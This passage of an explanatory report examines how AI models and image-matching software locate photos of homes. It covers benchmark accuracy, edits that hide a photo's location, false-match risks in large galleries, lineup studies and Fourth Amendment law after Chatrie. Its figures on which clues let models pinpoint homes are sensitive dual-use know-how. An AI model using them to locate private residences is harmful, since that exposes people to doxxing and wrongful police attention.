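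These results reveal very little about rooms in private homes, because DoxBench has no photos of them. Luo and colleagues left them out for legal and ethical reasons. The set has some indoor photos of public places, but it is unclear how many. The ten kinds of clue the models used most included license plates, street signs, house numbers, road layouts, plants and trash bins. None of these would normally be visible in a laundry room. The models were also 11.1 percentage points less accurate on photos taken at or next to a home with nobody in the picture than on photos of a person in a public place.

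Newer models can place a larger share of ordinary photos. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 525 photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks. Google's Gemini-3-Flash came within one kilometer of the correct location for 25.7% of the photos, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for 17.0%, for less than 20 cents per photo. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from DoxBench, because the photos were different and the one-kilometer circle was about three times as large. All 525 photos were taken outdoors.

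The clues Gemini-3-Flash used varied with how precise its answer was. It mentioned signs for 69.2% of the photos it placed within one kilometer. For photos it placed only roughly, it relied more on plants and climate, mentioning each for 75.4%. A plain room has almost none of these clues, except perhaps a detergent label or a tree outside the window.

Visible text seems to make a photo much easier to locate. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on several sets of photos. About 85% of the photos in one set, which resembled pictures on social media, contained text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of that set within one kilometer of the correct location. On street images from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 kilometers. The two sets differed in other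 ways too, so text may not explain the whole gap.

Some direct evidence suggests that interior photos are harder to locate. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) tested GeoCLIP, a network that matches photos with map coordinates, and found it less accurate for pictures of kitchens and toilets, even when it only had to identify the continent.

Web search can make up for some missing knowledge. When Luo and colleagues tested o3 on 50 street photos from across the United States, it placed 16% of them within 564 meters of the correct location without tools and 34% with them. But *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models on 810 images and found that neither web search nor reasoning reliably improved the results when a photo had few clues. Scores were also up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others.

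### Using clues to narrow a gallery search

Reasoning from clues could also help when the home is in the gallery. For example, if an AI model could identify a photo as coming from Arizona, the software could search only Arizona listings and ignore similar rooms in other states. It is unclear whether Raven does anything like this.

The danger is that a wrong guess would remove the right home from the search. Suppose that software ranks the right home first in 60% of nationwide searches, and in 75% of searches limited to the right state. These two percentages are invented. In the test by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right state for 49.5% of the pictures. If the software searched only the state that the model named, it would succeed for:

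0.495 × 0.75 = 37% of photos

That is much worse than searching the whole country. Limiting the search to the state the model guesses would help only if the guess were right more than 80% of the time (0.60 / 0.75). It might be better to search several likely states, or to search everywhere and use the model's guess only to choose between close candidates.

Even a correct guess may not separate lookalike homes by the same builder, since they may all be in the same state.

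Investigators sometimes have information from outside the photo that limits where the home could be, such as the places named in the escort ad for the missing girl from Ohio. This information can safely rule out far more homes than a guess based on the style of the kitchen cabinets.

The view through a window could be useful after the interior search. Suppose the software has found 100 homes with similar laundry rooms, and the query image shows part of the street. The software could then compare the view with street images from outside only those 100 homes. With five panoramas near each home, each cut into 24 images as in Amsterdam, it would have to search 12,000 images. The Amsterdam system worked best with a gallery of that size, but its first result was still usually wrong, so the view would be better for shortening the list of homes than for choosing one. It is uncertain whether the comparison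 would work for ordinary homes, especially when the window faces a backyard.

### Altering photos to hide where they were taken

Because AI models depend so much on small clues, people can make a photo harder to locate by changing those clues before they share it. Shi and colleagues developed GeoShift, which does this automatically. An AI model chooses a false location with a similar climate and landscape, and then an image editor changes a few details to match that location. In a picture of a sailing ship in San Diego, for example, GeoShift changed the ship's name, replaced the word "Berkeley" with "Sydney", and swapped the American flag for an Australian one.

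About three edits per photo cut the share of photos that Gemini-3-Flash placed within one kilometer of the true location from 25.7% to 3.8%, and the share for GPT-5-mini from 17.0% to 2.5%. Removing the clues instead was much less effective, leaving GPT-5-mini at 10.9%. When a model still found the right place, it had often detected contradictions among the clues.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead made tiny changes across the whole picture. They used an image generator to alter each photo until GeoCLIP associated it with a false location, while keeping it almost the same to people. They tested five commercial models on street images and on DoxBench photos taken around homes. After the changes, each model placed fewer than 5% of the photos within one kilometer of their true location. On DoxBench photos showing a person near a home, GPT-5's score fell from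 19.1% to 2.3%.

Some of this protection can be undone. On a smaller group of photos, Wang and colleagues' alterations raised GPT-5's average error from about 20 kilometers to 194 kilometers. Software that removes this kind of alteration reduced the error to 50 kilometers.

Neither method seems likely to stop software that matches photos of the same room. GeoShift leaves most of the picture unchanged. The original and edited photos had an average cosine similarity of 0.979 when compared using the network CLIP, so an embedding search would probably still rank the right listing about as high as before. Wang and colleagues' method deliberately preserves edges, and re-ranking depends on edges and corners lining up, such as those of the tiles and the window frame.

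Shi and colleagues included a "visual match" test, which instructed the AI models to go by a photo's overall appearance instead of its individual clues. With that instruction, Gemini-3-Flash placed 5.7% of the edited photos within one kilometer, up from 3.8%, while GPT-5-mini did slightly worse. But the models had no gallery to search, so they had to come up with similar-looking places themselves. The test therefore doesn't show whether GeoShift would protect a photo from a tool like Raven.

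To hide a room from image matching, someone editing the photo would have to change the fixed details that also appear in the listing, such as the tile pattern, pipes and window shape. That would alter the photo much more than changing a sign or a flag. Homeowners may find it more effective to have old listing photos hidden before anybody copies them.

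## How wrong homes are named, and what a match can prove

A search ranks every photo in the gallery, so some home always comes first, even when the right one isn't there. Face recognition has the same problem because it also ranks embeddings, and most research on the problem is about faces. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) links false arrests to searches for people who weren't in the gallery. Most academic tests, including those of AirRoom and ILIAS, leave this situation out because every query has a correct match in the gallery.

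### Why larger galleries contain closer lookalikes

A larger gallery has more wrong homes in it, so the closest of them is likely to look more like the query image. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured this effect with police mugshots. They left the right person out of each gallery. The most similar remaining face had an average cosine similarity to the query photo of 0.181 in a gallery of 500 photos, 0.249 in one of 5,000 and 0.406 in one of 24,000.

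This can happen even if the software compares two photos just as well. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (Friedman, Djanian and colleagues, 2020) simulated people with ten measurements each and searched for them in galleries of different sizes. The right person came first in about 58% of searches among 1,000 people, but in fewer than 15% among 64,000. The error rate for deciding whether two records belonged to the same person stayed about the same.

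Extra measurements could make up for the larger gallery. A photo that shows more of a room might help in the same way, but the simulated measurements were unrelated to one another, unlike the standard fittings in a builder's house.

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, give a formula for the risk across a whole gallery:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

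Here, f is the chance that a given wrong home scores high enough for the software to report it, and N is the number of wrong homes in the gallery. The chance that one wrong home scores too low to be reported is 1 − f, so the chance that all N do is (1 − f)^N.

Suppose f is only 1 in 10 million, but the gallery has 10 million homes:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 = 63%

With a million homes the risk would be about 10%, and with 100 million it would be almost 100%. To keep the risk to 1% with 10 million homes, f would have to be about 1 in a billion. A false match does less harm when the right home is also in the gallery, because the right home may score higher. When the right home is missing, any address the software reports is wrong.

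The formula assumes that f is the same for every home and that the comparisons are independent, so one false match doesn't make another more likely. The first assumption doesn't hold for faces. Drozdowski and colleagues found that false matches between a man and a woman were about a tenth as likely as between two people of the same sex. In one-to-one comparisons, two women were almost four times as likely to produce a false match as two men. But when men made up 90% of the gallery, searches for men had the higher risk because there were many more men to confuse them with. The formula also predicted somewhat higher risks than the experiments measured.

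### Identical apartments and builders' interiors

Homes probably fit these assumptions even less well than faces do. Suppose a gallery includes 300 houses with the same builder's laundry room as the query image, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a false match. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. For a laundry room with a unique design, f might be 1 in 10 billion, so the chance of a false match among 10 million homes would be 0.1%. An average error rate for the whole gallery would not show this difference.

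Identical apartments are worse still. Suppose a building has 40 apartments with the same kitchen, ten of which are in the gallery, and the query image shows only standard fittings. The right apartment has a 10 in 40 chance of being in the gallery. If it is there, the software has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing it from the ten lookalikes. The chance of naming the right apartment is therefore:

10/40 × 1/10 = 1/40

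Adding the other 30 apartments to the gallery wouldn't help, because the software would have to choose from 40. A higher minimum score wouldn't help either, because the wrong apartments look the same as the right one.

The match may still identify the right building, much as lookalike hotel rooms can identify a chain. Police would see the problem if the software showed all ten apartments, but if it showed only one, they might not realize that there were others.

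### How coverage changes the odds

Suppose that software correctly names 60% of the homes that the gallery covers. In 10% of all the remaining cases, it names a wrong home, and otherwise it returns no address. The remaining cases include covered homes that the software failed to name as well as homes missing from the gallery. With these invented percentages, 1,000 query images would produce the following results:

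| Coverage | Right address | Wrong address | No address | Share of named addresses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 240 | 76 | 684 | 76% |
| 24% | 144 | 86 | 770 | 63% |
| 10% | 60 | 94 | 846 | 39% |

The software matches photos equally well in every row, but at 10% coverage most of the addresses it names are wrong. The 24% figure comes from the earlier estimate for laundry rooms.

Police can't judge how far to trust an address from a test that uses only homes known to be in the gallery. They also need to know the gallery's coverage and how often the software names a home when it should return nothing.

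A stricter minimum score could help a lot. If it cut the 60% to 50% and the 10% to 1%, then at 10% coverage police would get 50 right addresses and about ten wrong ones per 1,000 photos, so 84% would be right. That is ten fewer right addresses and about 84 fewer wrong ones than with the looser minimum. With no minimum score, they would get 60 right addresses and 940 wrong ones.

### Can software tell when the right home is missing?

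A minimum score that works for clear photos may not work for poor ones. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a minimum using clear mugshots, then searched with photos they had blurred or reduced to a very low resolution. As quality fell, the software rejected nearly everyone, including more than 98% of the people who were in the gallery. Lowering the minimum would recover some of these people but also let through more false matches.

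The researchers got a better result by training ten networks from different random starting numbers and accepting a match only if all ten ranked the same person first. With clear photos, this kept almost everyone who was in the gallery and rejected 92–94% of those who weren't. Two networks weren't enough, because both ranked the same wrong person first for at least a third of the people missing from the gallery.

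Even a 6% error rate is serious when the gallery contains few of the people in the query photos. If it contained only a tenth of them, about a third of the unanimous choices would be wrong. With the poorest photos, the ten networks agreed on only 28–46% of the people who were in the gallery.

The same approach might work for homes, since different networks could rank different wrong laundry rooms as most similar to the query image. But they might all rank the same wrong room first if it had the same fittings as the room in the query image. The ten face networks shared a design and a set of training photos, so they could also make some of the same mistakes.

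Bhatta and colleagues used other photos of the top-ranked person to judge whether the person being searched for was in the gallery. A wrong person may rank first because of an expression or the lighting in one photo, but that person's other photos should then rank much lower. In a test with clear mugshots, where half the people searched for were in the gallery, there was about an 85% chance that the person was in the gallery if the top two photos showed the same person.

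A listing's photos usually show different rooms, so they can't support one another in this way. The method would be more useful if the gallery had two photos of the same laundry room, perhaps from sales in different years. If one ranked first and the other 5,000th, police should doubt the match, although a renovation could also explain the gap.

### When people compare lookalikes

An officer can compare the listing photo with the query image before anyone visits the address. But the software picks the most similar home from a huge gallery, so the two pictures may look convincingly alike even if they show different rooms.

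Argueta and colleagues studied a similar problem with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student learned a suspect's face by holding one photo and sorting eight others into two piles, one of the suspect and one of other people. After a short break, the student looked at a lineup of six photos, one at a time, and said whether each showed the suspect. Each student did this for six suspects.

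Some lineups included the real suspect, while others replaced the suspect with an innocent lookalike, the top result from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 photos. The other five photos (fillers) showed people less similar to the suspect and stayed the same whichever gallery the lookalike came from.

| Gallery | Lineups in which students chose the lookalike |
|---|---|
| 500 photos | 8.17% |
| 5,000 photos | 8.65% |
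| 24,000 photos | 20.19% |

When the real suspect was absent from the lineup, students correctly said so only 37.5% of the time with the largest gallery, compared with nearly 60% with the smallest. When the suspect was present, they picked that person about 55% of the time.

The 20.19% represents only 21 choices in 104 lineups. The experiment had only eight suspects, and two of them didn't appear in any lineup from the largest gallery. Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest gallery and 5.8 with the smallest, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages also include students who chose a filler.

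Real galleries are far larger. Michigan police searched about 49 million photos in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner picked the ninth. Argueta and colleagues cite research in which longer candidate lists led professional examiners to make more mistakes, so giving police a long list of homes also has disadvantages.

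The results for faces don't apply directly to rooms. A witness relies on memory, while an officer can spend an hour comparing two pictures of a room side by side, which should make some mistakes easier to catch. But two apartments are more likely than two unrelated people to look identical, and a home, unlike a face, can have new residents within weeks.

The Notre Dame experiment is more relevant as a warning about checks that repeat the software's work. If the software chose a house because of its green tile and corner window, an officer learns very little by confirming that both pictures show them.

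### Checks that could confirm or exclude an address

A check is useful if the right home would probably pass it and a wrong one would probably fail. At 10% coverage, the earlier example produced 60 right addresses and 94 wrong ones. Suppose police check for a detail that 90% of the right homes have, but only 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 right addresses and about nine wrong ones, so the share of right addresses rises from 39% to 85%. If 90% of the wrong homes also have the detail, because it came with the house, the share stays at 39%.

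Accidental details, such as the chipped tile, are therefore more useful than standard fittings. An officer could also ask the builder how many homes have the same interior and look at photos of several of them. The match is more convincing if a colleague picks the same home without knowing which one the software chose.

A contradiction, such as a window on the wrong side of the door or a room that is a mirror image of the one in the query image, can rule out an address faster than similarities can confirm one. Police would have to allow for renovations and edited listing photos, but they shouldn't explain away every difference. In Detroit, police arrested Porcha Woodruff after a face search and a lineup in which a carjacking victim picked her. She had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description hadn't mentioned a pregnancy. The charges were later dropped.

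If another picture from the same investigation shows a kitchen that also matches the house, a coincidence is less likely, unless the builder put the same kitchen and laundry room together in other houses. Investigators can also rule out any house built after the query image was taken.

Police also need evidence from outside the photo, such as records of who lived at the address when it was taken, or an account that links a resident to the image. This evidence doesn't depend on how the room looks, so a resemblance that caused a false match is unlikely to make the wrong home pass this check too.

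### Could a match alone support a warrant?

Police in the United States generally need a warrant to search a home, and a judge can issue one only if there is probable cause. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court described probable cause as a "fair probability that contraband or evidence of a crime will be found" in the place to be searched. The justices didn't set a percentage, and they quoted an earlier decision's statement that probable cause can't usefully be reduced to neat rules.

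It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a warrant based only on a room match. A distinctive match with a low risk of error might create a fair probability that police had found the right room, but a match with one of 40 identical apartments almost certainly wouldn't. Most cases would fall between these, and to assess them a judge would need Raven's coverage and error rates, which are not available.

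Even after identifying the right room, police must still show that the things they want to find are probably there now and would help them catch or convict someone. If the query image is six years old and the house has sold since, the phone or computer they want is probably gone.

The judge could at least compare the two pictures, whereas a similarity score alone is harder to check. An application that showed both pictures, pointed out the accidental details and explained who lived there would be much stronger than one that said only that the address came from software.

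Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors can often use evidence from a search even if the warrant is later found invalid, as long as the officers reasonably relied on it. In a dissent in *Chatrie*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the exception doesn't apply when, for example, the warrant application contains a knowingly or recklessly false statement or offers almost no supporting facts. Prosecutors could therefore lose the exception if an officer told the judge that a match was certain, knowing that it wasn't.

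### Indiana's rule for faces

Under Indiana law, police who use face recognition to identify a suspect already need other evidence that the person committed the crime before they can hold a lineup. The text of the law appears in Counsel Stack's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), a page on a legal research site. The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), though Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026. They suggest that a law like this could have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

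The same law changed how police run lineups. According to the Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*, officers must tell witnesses that the suspect may not be in the lineup, choose fillers who fit the witness's description, and record how confident the witness is. Under a section published by Counsel Stack (2026), a defendant can generally use a violation of these rules to support a claim that the witness chose the wrong person.

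The rule doesn't cover Raven. The legal definition includes only software that analyzes facial features to help identify people, according to Counsel Stack's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). If Raven led police to a house and they put the resident's photo in a lineup, the rule wouldn't require other evidence unless they had also used face recognition. The rule restricts only lineups, not warrants or arrests.

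A similar rule for homes could prevent police from seeking a search warrant based only on a room match. That would protect people in lookalike homes, but it could slow a search for a child in danger, so the rule might need an exception for emergencies.

### Does *Chatrie* cover searches of listing photos?

Police would need a warrant to enter the home but may not need one to search a gallery of listing photos. That depends on whether using the gallery counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court considered a similar question about phone records in *Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026.

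A man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019. Police got a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over data on phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

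The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining these records was a search, even though they covered only two hours. People reasonably expect their phone's location to stay private. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The government argued that Chatrie gave up any right to privacy by sharing the data with Google. Courts have used this argument, the third-party doctrine, to let police obtain bank records without a warrant. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the government's argument because location records reveal much more about a person than bank records do, and because phone users don't truly share them in the sense of wanting a company to see them.

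Some of this reasoning could apply to listing photos. Kagan objected to databases that let police look back at anyone's movements without having chosen a suspect in advance. A gallery of homes similarly lets police search millions of interiors at once, nearly all belonging to people who have done nothing wrong. Homes also get especially strong protection. The opinion cites earlier rulings that police conducted a search when they measured heat coming from a house and when they used a radio beeper to learn whether something was inside one.

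If police know who took a photo and when, matching it to an address also places that person inside a particular home at a particular time, much like a phone's location record would. Later owners and tenants didn't agree to publish the listing, though the seller may have.

There are stronger reasons not to extend *Chatrie* to published listings. Kagan compared location records to private photos in a user's Google account, but sellers want strangers to see listing photos, so those photos are "shared" in the sense that Location History wasn't. A listing photo shows a room on the day it was taken, while Location History typically recorded a person's position 720 times a day. Police could also look at a published listing without making a company hand over private records.

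Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion wouldn't obviously help residents either. Gorsuch thought Chatrie's location data was Chatrie's property, partly because users could edit it, delete it and keep others from accessing it. Residents usually don't own the listing photos of their homes, and hiding a photo on one website doesn't give them control of every copy. Alito and Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented and would have ruled that even obtaining the phone data wasn't a search.

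Under *Chatrie*, searching a gallery of published listing photos probably isn't a Fourth Amendment search. This is less certain if the gallery includes photos that only real estate agents can see or that owners have had removed from public websites. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina, notes that the decision leaves open how to treat other large database searches to identify a suspect. The analysis mentions warrants for Google's records of who searched for particular words, but doesn't discuss photos of homes.

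How police narrow a list of results could also become a legal issue. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the geofence warrant let officers decide which users to investigate further without going back to a judge. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) likewise argued that a judge should find specific grounds for suspecting each person. If Raven gave police 100 possible addresses, they might look into the residents of all 100, although public records about those residents might not have the protection that phone data has.

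*Chatrie* has a more definite effect on what police can do after a match. If they want phone location records to check whether a suspect was in the house when the photo was taken, they now generally need a warrant, even for records covering a short period. The Court left room for emergencies, so police might not need one if a child were in immediate danger.
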